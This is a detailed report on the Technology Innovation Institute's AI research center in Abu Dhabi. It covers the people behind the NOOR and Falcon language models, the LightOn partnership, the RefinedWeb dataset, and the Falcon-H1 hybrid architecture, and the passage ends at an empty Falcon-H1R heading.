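# The Technology Innovation Institute's AI and Digital Science Research Center and its researchers

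## What is the center, and how did it come to build language models?

The AI and Digital Science Research Center is one of ten research centers at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi. TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the government body that sets the emirate's research strategy. The center built Falcon, a family of language models that TII began to release in 2023 and that anyone can download.

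The center had other names before its present one. In December 2021, TII (2021) gave Mérouane Debbah, who led its early work on language models, the title of chief researcher, or scientific head, for "AI & Telecoms Systems". By April 2022, TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022) 
described him as chief researcher of both the Digital Science Research Center and the AI Cross-Center Unit, which had its own director, Ebtesam Almazrouei. The present name appears in TII's staff biography *Prof. Mérouane Debbah*, which must date from 2022 or later because it lists prizes from that year. TII's titles list the AI Cross-Center Unit alongside the center, but in practice the unit was the center's language-model group, and it built both the Arabic model NOOR and the first Falcon models.

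A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is the usual measure of its size. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers measure training text in tokens. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, whether or not its makers also publish the training data and code. Falcon-40B has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1,000 billion tokens. LightOn, the Paris company that worked with TII on its early models, estimates in a filing that this is about 500 billion words (*Document d’enregistrement*, 2024).

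### A career in radio

Debbah took his doctorate at the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay and spent the next two decades in wireless communications. According to Khalifa University, where he now works, he was at Motorola's laboratory in Saclay from 1999 to 2002, at a telecommunications research center in Vienna until 2003, and an assistant professor at Eurecom, an institute on the French Riviera, until 2007. That year he became a full professor at CentraleSupélec, an engineering school near Paris, and took charge of the Alcatel-Lucent Chair on Flexible Radio, which TII describes as the first industrial chair in telecommunications in France. From 2014 to 2021 he was a vice-president of Huawei's research center in France, where he ran two laboratories at once, the Mathematical and Algorithmic Sciences Lab and the Lagrange Mathematical and Computing Research Center. TII hired him in 2021.

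TII lists his core areas as 5G, 6G, machine learning, random matrix theory and game theory. Radio engineers use the last two, which are branches of mathematics, to analyze wireless networks. When a base station with many antennas serves many phones, engineers describe the link as a table of numbers, one for each pair of antennas, and the entries shift more or less at random as people and cars move about. Random matrix theory shows that when such a table gets large, some of its overall properties, such as how much data the link can carry per antenna, settle near values that engineers can calculate in advance. They can then design for the average without simulating every location. They use game theory to study how devices in the same network behave when each sets its own transmission power and interferes with its neighbors.

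His aims in Abu Dhabi are clearest in a profile by MBZUAI, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, where he also became an adjunct professor in 2021. Two concerned phone networks. Operators understand the parts of a network but struggle to understand its quality from end to end, and he thought AI could help. They also lack good models of how a base station or a server uses energy, which makes it hard to decide which parts of the network to switch off and when. A third interest was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several machines, such as a swarm of drones, learn by trial and error to act together. He worried that these algorithms were not robust, because one that works for four drones may fail with five, six or seven, and nobody can guarantee that it won't.

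He was also working on reconfigurable intelligent surfaces, panels that passively reflect radio waves and might fill in dead spots. In 2022, while he was at TII, "Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces vs. Relaying" won him a prize from the IEEE Communications Society, a professional body for communications engineers. The paper compares these panels with relays, which receive a signal and send it out again. It is a fair example of the work his peers valued, though the date of the prize does not make it TII work.

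Little of this relates directly to language models. TII's biography of him does not mention them. The only hint is in MBZUAI's list of current topics, which ends with "exascale models", and the profile does not explain what those were. But much of the difficulty in training a large model lies in spreading one enormous calculation over many processors and keeping it stable. A group of applied mathematicians interested in distributed systems is a reasonable place to start, though it would lack people who had trained such a model.

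### The agreement with LightOn

LightOn had a few such people. Four scientists founded the company in 2016 to build an optical processor, a chip that computes with light. It switched to generative AI only in 2020. In May 2021 it trained PAGnol, a French model with 1.5 billion parameters, with a team from Inria, the French national computing institute. By LightOn's count, it had 25 staff at the end of 2022, 18 of them in technology.

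On 23 December 2021, TII (2021) announced that it and LightOn had signed a memorandum of understanding to build the NOOR platform, for "exascale computing for foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Exascale computers perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second. LightOn was to contribute its knowledge of large language models, its hardware and its training methods. TII was to use that knowledge to develop its own expertise and apply the results across its research centers.

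Debbah had broader aims for the platform than a better Arabic chatbot. He said it would create openings for AI businesses and build Abu Dhabi's credibility as a center for AI. The Arabic model was the "launch offering", meant to help make the United Arab Emirates a hub for language research. He hoped the platform would eventually build models for all of TII's centers to use. On this account, the center took up language models to supply a general tool to colleagues in other fields, and Arabic text was a sensible first product. The announcement also describes TII and LightOn as "ready to take on climate change, drug development and other societal challenges", but it doesn't explain how a text model would help.

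### NOOR

The model, NOOR (Arabic for "light"), arrived less than four months later, on 13 April 2022. It had 10 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as PAGnol. TII called it the largest and most powerful Arabic language model to date, though the only evidence of its power in the announcement was its size.

Its design was close to that of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Both are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token at a time, based on the tokens that came before. TII made some updates, including a better way to represent each token's position in the sequence. The training text mixed web pages with books, poetry, news and technical writing. Most raw web text is of poor quality, so the team built a machine-learning filter that kept pages resembling a set of good reference texts and removed spam. Almazrouei said that collecting and cleaning the data took months.

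The team trained the model on 128 Nvidia A100 processors, using a method called 3D parallelism. Training 10 billion parameters with the usual methods takes about 160 gigabytes of memory before the model processes any text, and a single A100 has only 40 or 80. So the engineers split the work in three ways at once. Different groups of processors work on different batches of text, different processors within a group hold different layers of the model, and several processors share the arithmetic inside each layer.

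This was a powerful machine for 2022, but it was not exascale, and the word in the platform's name described an ambition. Nvidia rates an A100 at about 312 trillion low-precision operations a second, so 128 of them can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁶, or 4% of the exascale threshold of 10¹⁸.

TII's two announcements give different impressions of who did the work. In December, TII stressed what it would learn from LightOn, and listed a data pipeline ("crawling, filtering and curation at scale") and large-scale training and serving among the things the joint project would deliver. In April, TII repeated nearly the same list in nearly the same words, but credited the pipeline to "researchers at TII" and the training and serving to "TII's specialists", with whom LightOn had "joined forces". Both versions could be true if TII's people learned quickly, and Abdulaziz Alshamsi, a researcher and doctoral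 student at the institute, did speak of training workshops that gave the team the tools for the project. But four months is a short time to acquire that expertise, and the April wording probably understates LightOn's part.

### What LightOn told investors

LightOn's own account does not settle the matter. The registration document for its stock market listing, which the French market regulator approved in October 2024, covers its models, customers, contracts and risks but contains surprisingly little about TII. LightOn counts 12 language models of its own since 2020 and describes the main ones, including Lyra-fr, a French model of the same size as NOOR from the same few months, but not NOOR itself. The section on important contracts covers only the telecom group Orange and the computer maker HPE. TII does appear as the maker of Falcon-40B, which LightOn adapted in July 2023 into its own assistant,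 Alfred. By then TII's work was helping LightOn rather than the reverse, and LightOn kept building its product on TII's model until it switched to Meta's Llama 3 in the summer of 2024.

LightOn also describes some customers without naming them. It reports that a research institute in Europe, the Middle East or Africa used its toolkit, Forge, to build a model with more than 100 billion parameters. It also reports that a single customer supplied 85% of its revenue in 2022 and 95% in 2023, under a contract that has since ended. In both years, it says, some of its employees worked with a foreign client on a project to create a language model, through an outside firm that handled their employment, until the project finished in 2023.

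The unnamed customer in these passages may be TII, though nothing in them confirms it. The region and the years fit, the largest of the early Falcon models had 180 billion parameters, and LightOn staff later worked on Falcon. If the customer was TII, it paid about €1.6 million of LightOn's €1.85 million revenue in 2022 and about €7.6 million of its €7.97 million revenue in 2023. The partnership would then have been a modest expense for a state laboratory but nearly all of LightOn's business. That would also explain some of LightOn's reticence, since a company about to list its shares has little reason to dwell on a former client.

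### To Khalifa University

Debbah helped lead the development of Falcon, which made TII well known in 2023. He left the institute that year, and Hakim Hacid later became the center's chief researcher. Debbah stayed in Abu Dhabi and returned to radio research, joining Khalifa University to set up its 6G Research Center. In an interview for the university's *Beyond the network* (2025), he described 6G as a rare chance to redefine how networks and intelligence develop together.

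He kept working on language models after he left, though. In 2024 his group introduced TelecomGPT, a model for the telecommunications industry that lets operators diagnose and adjust a network by asking in ordinary language. An Arabic version followed. The group also started an open benchmark for such models with the GSM Association, which represents mobile operators. It is now working on what it calls large perceptive models, which take in signals from many kinds of devices as well as text. In his example, a user asks the system to cut their home's energy use while they are away, and the system resets the appliances and charging schedules. This is close to the program he described in 2021, which also included energy use, but a language model now does part of the work.

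He is now professor and founding senior director of Khalifa University's Digital Future Institute. In its biography *Merouane Debbah*, the university says that his work "led to the development of" NOOR in 2022, Falcon in 2023 and the Falcon Foundation in 2024. NOOR and Falcon date from his time at TII, but the Falcon Foundation came after he had left. He may have kept an advisory role at TII, or the university may be generous about what his earlier work made possible. Neither of the university's two biographies of him mentions an advisory role, and the one line about 2024 is weak evidence for it.

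## Who built the first Falcon models, and where did they go?

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of the work to August 2022, four months after NOOR, when the group began writing its own software for preparing data and training models. Training started that December. TII (2023) announced Falcon-40B on 15 March 2023 and called it "proprietary", but in May it released the model for anyone to download. CXOToday reported that the release was under the open Apache 2.0 license. Falcon-180B finished training in the first half of the year and came out in September. The full paper followed in November.

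### RefinedWeb

The group's first problem was a shortage of text. Under the scaling rules researchers followed in 2022, a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the largest public English datasets contained. Most developers also believed that a good model needed curated text, such as books and technical papers, which is slow to collect and often raises legal problems. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) set out to show that web pages would be enough if they were cleaned well.

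They started from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and built a pipeline called Macrodata Refinement. It first drops pages by their address, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words. It also drops Wikipedia and other well-known sources of good text, so that developers can add those separately without repeating them. It then extracts the main text of each page, without menus and advertisements, and identifies the language. After this stage 48% of the original documents remain, and most of those removed are in languages other than English.

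Next, quality filters remove pages that are repetitive, have an unusual length or contain too many symbols relative to words. They also delete stray lines such as "3 likes", and discard the whole page if those lines make up more than 5% of it. This leaves 23% of the original documents. Unlike NOOR's builders, the group used simple rules for this step because it feared that a learned filter would introduce its own biases.

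The last stage removes duplicates, which cuts the remaining text by about half. The group found near-copies with a method called MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping five-word runs, turns every run into a number by a fixed scrambling rule, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the fraction of their combined runs that appear in both, so repeating this with many rules gives an estimate of how much the documents overlap. The group used 9,000 rules, while The Pile, the most popular public curated dataset, had used 10. A separate step removes any passage of more than 50 tokens that is repeated exactly elsewhere.

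Roughly 11% or 12% of CommonCrawl remains after these steps, or about 5 trillion tokens of English. The percentage is approximate because the group counts documents in the early stages and tokens in the later ones. The group published a sample of 600 billion tokens, or 500 billion according to the NeurIPS version of Penedo and colleagues' paper.

To test the data, the group trained small models that differed only in their training data, and averaged their accuracy over six tasks. Models with 1 billion parameters scored 56.2% after training on RefinedWeb and 53.4% after training on The Pile. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 59.8% and 57.9%. The group then trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, and these matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models. A control model trained on The Pile did about as well as another group's Pile model, so the training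 code probably didn't cause the gains.

The result is good evidence that curated text isn't necessary, but weaker evidence that it is worse. When the group ran The Pile through its own filters and removed duplicates, two thirds of the text disappeared and the 1-billion-parameter model's score rose to 55.2%. That closed nearly two thirds of the gap with RefinedWeb, so much of The Pile's weakness came from repetition and clutter. RefinedWeb also beat C4, an older and carefully filtered web dataset, by only 0.5 and 0.2 points. Its main advantage over C4 was size. C4 has about 360 billion tokens, so training a model like Falcon-180B on it would have required repeating the text many times. Despite its finding, the group added some books, code and conversations to the web text when it trained the Falcon models.

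### Three models

| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 40 billion | 180 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 214 | 25 | 19 |
| Nvidia A100 processors | 384 | 384 | up to 4,096 |
| Compute, in petaflop-days | 730 | 2,800 | 43,500 |

Under the scaling rules of the time, a model needed about 20 training tokens per parameter. The two larger models were trained on close to that number, and Falcon-7B on ten times as many. Training a small model for that long is an inefficient way to get a good score, but the finished model needs little compute to run, and Falcon-7B fits on a laptop.

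Readers can check the compute figures with a standard rule of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Falcon-180B that gives 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²), or 3.78 × 10²⁴ operations. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is 43,750 petaflop-days, within 1% of the reported figure. TII said in March 2023 that Falcon-40B took 75% of the compute of GPT-3, and the rule gives 76%.

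The 4,096 A100s that trained Falcon-180B have a combined rated speed of about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That made the machine exascale, at least on paper, unlike NOOR's. The run would have taken 34 days at the rated speed, and real training runs reach only part of that speed.

TII rented this machine's processors from Amazon, choosing a cheaper setup with 40 gigabytes of memory per processor and fairly slow links between them. Much of the engineering went into working around those limits. The group wrote its own training software, Gigatron, which combined the three-way split used for NOOR with a method that also divides up the running figures the optimizer keeps for every parameter. CXOToday also mentions a custom routine for multiplying matrices.

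The models were conventional. Almazrouei and colleagues followed the design of Google's PaLM, tested each choice on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and passed over newer designs such as state-space models, which nobody had yet proved at large scale. Their most useful change was to attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. A model normally keeps a separate record of the earlier text for each of its attention "heads", and these records fill up memory. An existing method makes all the heads share one record, but this works poorly when the heads are split across several processors, because each processor then needs its own copy. Falcon instead gives each processor's group of heads its own shared record, which uses no more memory than the copies would and lets the records differ.

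Falcon models ranked highly in 2023. Falcon-40B reached first place in May on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to *Newly launched Falcon Foundation wants to boost the development of open-source AI*, published by GFCC, a federation of competitiveness councils to which TII belongs. A September release carried by Zawya placed Falcon-180B between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In November its builders called it one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large, but warned that laboratories tested their models in different ways and that they could compare Falcon with GPT-4 on only a few tasks. Newer models overtook Falcon long ago.

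### Who did the work

The RefinedWeb paper lists five of its nine authors under LightOn: Guilherme Penedo, Daniel Hesslow, Alessandro Cappelli, Baptiste Pannier and Julien Launay. It lists the other four, Quentin Malartic, Ruxandra Cojocaru, Hamza Alobeidli and Ebtesam Almazrouei, under TII. The November paper lists all fourteen of its authors, including these nine, under TII. If TII was the unnamed foreign client in LightOn's filing, the use of an outside employer would explain how the same people could appear under either name.

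The November paper lists its authors alphabetically, but an appendix sets out who did what. The table below groups the contributors by the affiliation they gave in the RefinedWeb paper. "Inference" means running a finished model.

| Task | LightOn in the RefinedWeb paper | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Training software | Pannier, Hesslow | none |
| Pretraining | Pannier, Launay, Hesslow | none |
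| Checking the hardware | Pannier, Launay, Hesslow | none |
| Inference | Hesslow, Pannier, Penedo | none |
| Web data | Penedo, Cappelli | Cojocaru, Malartic, Alobeidli |
| Curated data | Cappelli | Goffinet, Malartic, Cojocaru, Alshamsi |
| Infrastructure | Penedo | Mazzotta, Goffinet |
| Experiments on data | Launay, Cappelli, Hesslow | Cojocaru, Malartic |
| Experiments on design | Launay, Hesslow, Pannier | Goffinet, Malartic, Noune |
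| Fine-tuning | Cappelli, Penedo, Pannier, Launay | Malartic, Goffinet |
| Evaluation | Launay, Hesslow | Malartic |
| Writing the paper | Launay, Hesslow, Cappelli, Pannier | Almazrouei |
| Leadership | Launay | Almazrouei, Debbah |

The LightOn group appears in every row, and it alone wrote the training software and ran the training. The other authors did most of the work on curated data and infrastructure and a good share of the experiments. Malartic appears in six rows, the most of anyone outside the LightOn group. By 2023 TII clearly had its own expertise in data, but it still relied mainly on three people from Paris to train a very large model.

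The list is imperfect because a row may represent a week's work or a year's, and because four of the five people who wrote the paper came from LightOn. But the fifth was Almazrouei, and the paper appeared under TII's name, so the institute presumably accepted this account of the project.

The publicity was less careful about credit. TII's announcement of Falcon-40B credited the AI Cross-Center Unit, quoted Debbah and Almazrouei, whom it called "project lead of LLMs", and named nobody from LightOn. *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei*, a biography on the site of the technology analysis firm Constellation Research, goes further and credits her with directing and spearheading all three models. "Directed" is compatible with the appendix, which lists her under leadership, though it lists Launay and Debbah there too. That biography also credits her with developing NOOR, as does the one in *Connecting the world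 and beyond* (2024), published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. This claim is harder to accept because TII itself credited NOOR to a team.

When TII (2024) named Hakim Hacid the center's chief researcher, it listed "the launch of Falcon" in his record. Hacid joined TII in 2022 but is not one of the fourteen authors. He may have helped in a way that doesn't earn authorship, or TII may have meant the Falcon 2 models, which came out in May 2024 while he was acting chief researcher.

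Kahn (2024), in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup*, overstated the overlap with the Falcon team by describing Launay's new company as the work of "the team that built" Falcon. Only four of the company's founders are among the fourteen authors.

### Adaptive ML

That company is Adaptive ML. According to French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week*, several of the Falcon researchers joined Hugging Face's Amsterdam office in the summer of 2023, while Hugging Face was adding Falcon to its platform, and left that fall to start their own business. They had left TII before Falcon-180B was released. Launay became chief executive, Pannier chief technology officer, and Hesslow and Cappelli research scientists.

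The other two founders also had links to Falcon. Axel Marmet had worked with the four at LightOn and, according to French Tech Journal, on Falcon too, though the paper's acknowledgements mention him only for discussions. Olivier Cruchant was the Amazon engineer acknowledged in the paper for helping to scale up to 4,096 processors.

In March 2024 the company, which then had nine employees, announced $20 million in funding led by the investment firm Index Ventures. Its product was for the training that follows pretraining, which the Falcon paper had largely left for later. A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably do what a user wants. Developers usually correct this by paying people to rank the model's answers, then training it to give answers more like the ones they preferred. This is expensive, and the rankings may have little to do with what a particular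 business needs. Adaptive proposed to train models on what a company's own staff and customers did after reading an answer, and to reduce the need for human judges by having a second AI model criticize the answers. The method needs access to a model's parameters, so it works on open models such as Falcon but not on those that OpenAI or Anthropic keep private.

Datadog (2026), an American company whose software monitors other companies' computer systems, announced on 30 June 2026 that it had bought Adaptive ML. The team was to join Datadog's AI laboratory.

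### Penedo and FineWeb

Penedo also went to Hugging Face, but stayed and kept working on web data. Penedo had trained as an aerospace engineer before moving to machine learning, and was the first author of the RefinedWeb paper. Penedo's next project at Hugging Face was FineWeb, which *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes as 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 CommonCrawl snapshots.

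FineWeb grew directly out of the Falcon work. According to the dataset's page, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the team first meant it to be a fully open copy of RefinedWeb. TII had published about an eighth of RefinedWeb, but Hugging Face released all of FineWeb, and extra filtering steps made it better than the original. Hugging Face also published the exact scripts and datatrove, the software that processed the text across thousands of processor cores, so other researchers could repeat the work. The RefinedWeb sample alone had not allowed this. A later version, FineWeb2, covers more than 1,000 languages.

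Penedo has since left Hugging Face as well. Tech.eu's *Robotics has a data problem. Macrodata Labs wants to solve it* (2026) reports that Penedo and Hynek Kydlíček, a colleague on FineWeb, founded Macrodata Labs, which raised $4 million in June 2026. Its first product, Refiner, prepares video and sensor recordings for training robots. Both names recall Macrodata Refinement, the pipeline behind RefinedWeb, and the idea is similar. Penedo thinks that robotics companies spend too much effort collecting more data and too little improving what they have. Their data is harder to clean than web text, though. Simple rules can remove a spam page, but software that prepares a video of someone washing dishes has to detect when the person picks up a plate and where their hands are.

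### Almazrouei

Almazrouei, like Debbah, came to language models from telecommunications. She earned a master's degree and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Khalifa University, and worked for the telecom companies BT and Etisalat. According to her biography for the conference World AI Cannes, she set up teams at TII for generative AI, computer vision, AI theory, data analytics and very large computing platforms. She was still director of the AI Cross-Center Unit in March 2023. Later that year, her author page on Amazon's cloud computing site listed her as the unit's executive director and acting chief AI researcher. Her published work on Falcon consists of the two papers and an article, written with Amazon staff, about how TII trained Falcon-40B on Amazon's cloud.

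After TII she founded AIE3, a company that sells AI products and advice, and began working with ITU. In May 2024 Gulf Today's *Emirati woman spearheads building global AI ecosystems* reported that she would chair the board of the AI for Good Impact Initiative, which aimed to raise 20 million Swiss francs a year for AI projects, particularly in developing countries. ITU listed her as a senior AI consultant in October 2024. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, ITU's report on its July 2025 summit, lists her as chairperson of the initiative and as executive director of an office for AI and advanced technology at the Department of Finance. ITU's website for the July 2026 summit still described the initiative's chair as the founder of AIE3.

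She left TII between late September 2023 and early February 2024. The September 2023 release on Falcon-180B gives her TII titles, as does Women in Tech's *Global Leadership*, a profile for an award she received that month (Gulf Today, 2023). The November paper does not narrow the dates, because it also lists people under TII who had already left. The World AI Cannes biography for her talk on 8 February 2024 described her TII posts as past, and five days later World Governments Summit's *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei* (2024) listed her only as the founder of AIE3.

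Debbah left during 2023 and Launay that summer, so all three people credited with leadership in the Falcon paper had gone within a year of the first announcement. The earliest sign of a successor is a spring 2024 interview in Analytics India Magazine that identifies Hacid as executive director and acting chief researcher. That May, Aletihad (2024) included the AI Cross-Center Unit in his title, which made it the same post Almazrouei had held.

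## How have the team and its research changed under Hakim Hacid?

Hacid's background is in data mining rather than radio. According to the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), he earned his doctorate in data mining and databases at the University of Lyon and spent six years at Bell Labs, a telecommunications laboratory. He was then an associate professor at Zayed University in the UAE, where he chaired the Computing and Applied Technologies Department. He joined TII in 2022 and served as the center's executive director and acting chief researcher after Debbah and Almazrouei left. He became chief researcher on 18 September 2024 and remained executive director.

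TII lists Hacid's interests as machine learning, data science, information retrieval, security and "Edge ML", which means running models on phones, sensors and other small devices instead of in data centers. Of these, Edge ML is the most visible in what the center has built under him.

### A mostly new team

TII's announcement of the appointment included no staff numbers, so author lists are the best measure of how the team changed. They indicate headcount only roughly, because they leave out support staff and papers differ in whether they list everyone who helped or only a core group.

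*Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) has 17 authors, of whom only Malartic, Cojocaru and Alobeidli were among the 14 on the 2023 Falcon paper. *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) followed three months later, with seven authors, none of them from the 2023 paper. Six of them, Jingwei Zuo, Maksim Velikanov, Ilyas Chahed, Younes Belkada, Dhia Eddine Rhaiem and Guillaume Kunsch, were the core contributors TII named when it launched Falcon-H1 in May 2025. TII credited everyone else as the "Falcon LLM team". A different group of ten presented a reasoning model in *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026). Another eight people, Alkaabi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, built a test of Emirati Arabic, described in *Alyah*.

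| Work | Date | People named | Of the 2023 fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | June 2023 | 9 | 9 |
| First Falcon models | November 2023 | 14 | 14 |
| Falcon2-11B | July 2024 | 17 | 3 |
| Falcon Mamba | October 2024 | 7 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1, core contributors only | May 2025 | 6 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| Alyah | January 2026 | 8 | 1 |

The lists from 2024 onward contain 32 different names, 29 of them new since 2023. The team has probably grown, but not necessarily from 14 to 32, since the later figure covers several projects over a year and a half. People missing from a list haven't necessarily left. Alobeidli, for example, is missing from the Falcon Mamba and Falcon-H1R papers but reappears on Alyah.

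The author lists are better evidence of how the center organizes its work. By 2026 the center had at least three groups. Zuo and Velikanov's group designs and pretrains models, another works on reasoning, and a third works on Arabic. Hacid is the only person on all four full lists since 2024, always last, where the head of a laboratory usually appears. The most important change is that Zuo and Velikanov's group now does pretraining inside TII, whereas people from LightOn ran it for the first Falcon models.

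### From attention to a running memory

Falcon2-11B was still a transformer, but much smaller than Falcon-180B. TII designed it to run on a single processor with 24 gigabytes of memory and trained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about one and a half times as much compute as training Falcon-40B. In return, TII got a model that scored higher than Falcon-40B and takes roughly a quarter as much compute to run. The later Falcon3 family ranged from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters.

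Falcon Mamba was a bigger departure because it used the state-space design that the 2023 group had passed over as unproven. Almazrouei and colleagues had also thought changes to a model's design rarely improved its scores as much as better data did.

The attraction of a state-space model is its cost on long texts. A transformer's record of earlier tokens grows with the text, and so does the work for each new token. A state-space model keeps a memory of fixed size instead, and updates it once per token. In simplified form:

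h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + B(t) × x(t)

y(t) = C(t) × h(t)

Here x(t) is the incoming token in numerical form, h(t) is the memory after reading it, and y(t) is the output. The factor a(t) sets how much of the old memory is kept, B(t) sets what the new token adds, and C(t) sets what the model reads out. In Mamba, the design TII adopted, a(t), B(t) and C(t) depend on the token, so a filler word can leave the memory almost unchanged while a name changes it a lot. The memory is the same size after 100,000 tokens as after ten, but it compresses earlier text and may lose exact details, such as a phone number from an early page.

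Falcon Mamba has 7.3 billion parameters and uses no attention. When Zuo and colleagues had it generate 130,000 tokens on one processor, its speed and memory use stayed constant, while the transformer Mistral-7B slowed down and used steadily more memory. Falcon Mamba averaged 64.1 on the six tests of Hugging Face's first leaderboard, compared with 62.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 64.3 for Falcon2-11B.

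This shows that a model without attention can compete at that size, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The average was only 57.3 shortly before the end of training. A final stage on better text, with some worked tasks mixed in, raised the score on grade-school math from 21.8 to 52.5. Some of that text came from FineWeb-Edu, which was derived from the dataset Penedo built after leaving the Falcon project. Zuo and colleagues concluded that data and training matter more than architecture. They conceded that the model might be worse than transformers at learning a task from examples in the prompt. Its skill with very long texts was also unproven, because they had trained it on passages of at most about 8,000 tokens. They suggested that combining attention and state-space components might do better.

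### Inside a Falcon-H1 layer

Each layer of Falcon-H1 combines attention heads and state-space heads, which receive the same input at the same time. The attention heads can look up particular earlier tokens, and the state-space heads update a running memory. The layer joins the two outputs end to end, multiplies them by a matrix to restore the original width, and adds the result to its input. An MLP block then processes each token separately. Some outside researchers describe the layer as adding the two outputs, which is equivalent, because multiplying the joined outputs by one matrix gives the same result as multiplying each output by its own part of the matrix and then adding.

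*Hymba* (2024) ran attention and state-space heads side by side before TII did, but it averaged their outputs, so both had to be the same size. TII joined the outputs instead, which let it choose how much of each to use. *Falcon-H1* (2025) describes how the team divided the internal channels of a model of about 1.2 billion parameters into eight portions and tried all 21 ways of sharing them among attention, state-space heads and the MLP, measuring each version after 70 billion tokens. The best results came from giving attention a single portion, the smallest amount the experiment allowed. In the released half-billion-parameter model, attention accounts for 6.4% of the parameters and the state-space component for 34.6%, according to *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026).

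The memory saving can be calculated from the models' published dimensions. For each token it reads, Falcon2-11B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for eight groups of heads in each of 60 layers, or 122,880 numbers (2 × 128 × 8 × 60). Falcon-H1-7B has two groups and 44 layers, which gives 22,528. At two bytes per number, a text of 256,000 tokens would take about 12 gigabytes in Falcon-H1-7B and more than 60 in Falcon2-11B, although Falcon2-11B can't read texts that long. Falcon-H1-7B's state-space memory adds only about 70 megabytes, however long the text is. Its memory use still grows with the length of the text, unlike Falcon Mamba's, but at less than a fifth of Falcon2-11B's rate.

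TII compared the 34-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1 with Qwen2.5-32B, a transformer of similar size from China's Alibaba. Falcon-H1 was up to four times as fast at processing input and up to eight times as fast at generating output on long texts. It was slightly slower on short texts, which TII attributes to less mature software for state-space models.

TII reports that Falcon-H1's largest model, with 34 billion parameters, rivals or beats Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B in accuracy, though they are twice its size, and that the smallest model matches typical 7-billion-parameter models from 2024. TII also reports that the largest model rivals or beats Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-32B is slightly smaller, and TII tested it with its reasoning mode turned off.

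These models are small, but training them can still take a lot of compute. The largest was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, or more than 500 per parameter, compared with 19 for Falcon-180B. By the usual rule for estimating compute, its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, almost as many as Falcon-180B's.

The team also reversed two earlier training practices. Zuo and colleagues had saved much of Falcon Mamba's best and most scientific text for the later stages of training, but with Falcon-H1 they got better results by including the hardest material from the start. The 2023 group had also refused to repeat any text, while the new team found that it could reuse high-quality text more often without harm. This finding weakens part of the case for RefinedWeb, because a developer who can safely repeat good text has less need for trillions of tokens from the web.

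### An outside test of the hybrid

A hybrid model might rely on one component and ignore the other. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), the Valencia researchers Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó checked whether Falcon-H1-0.5B does this. They set one component's output to zero in all 36 layers, left the rest of the model running, and repeated the tests.

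| Test | Whole model | Without state-space | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 56.8% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 73.6% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 51.2% | 26.5% | 36.9% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5.6 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens. Perplexity became 53 times worse without the state-space component and 3.2 times worse without attention.

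The trained model clearly needs both attention and its state-space component, but the accuracy scores can't show much more, because removing either one leaves the model guessing on most tests. Borobia and colleagues also removed the same number of components at random and got nearly the same average accuracy, 20.3% against 19.8% without the state-space component. Perplexity worsens more without the state-space component than without attention, which fits TII's description of the model as relying mostly on its state-space heads. But the state-space component has over five times as many parameters as attention, so part of the extra damage comes from removing more of the model. The experiment also covers only the smallest Falcon-H1 and can't show how well a model trained without one component would perform.

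Other researchers have worked with the design too. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests whether Falcon-H1 with its attention turned off can quickly draft text for the whole model to check. TII has also contributed the architecture to Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large models.

### Falcon-H1R

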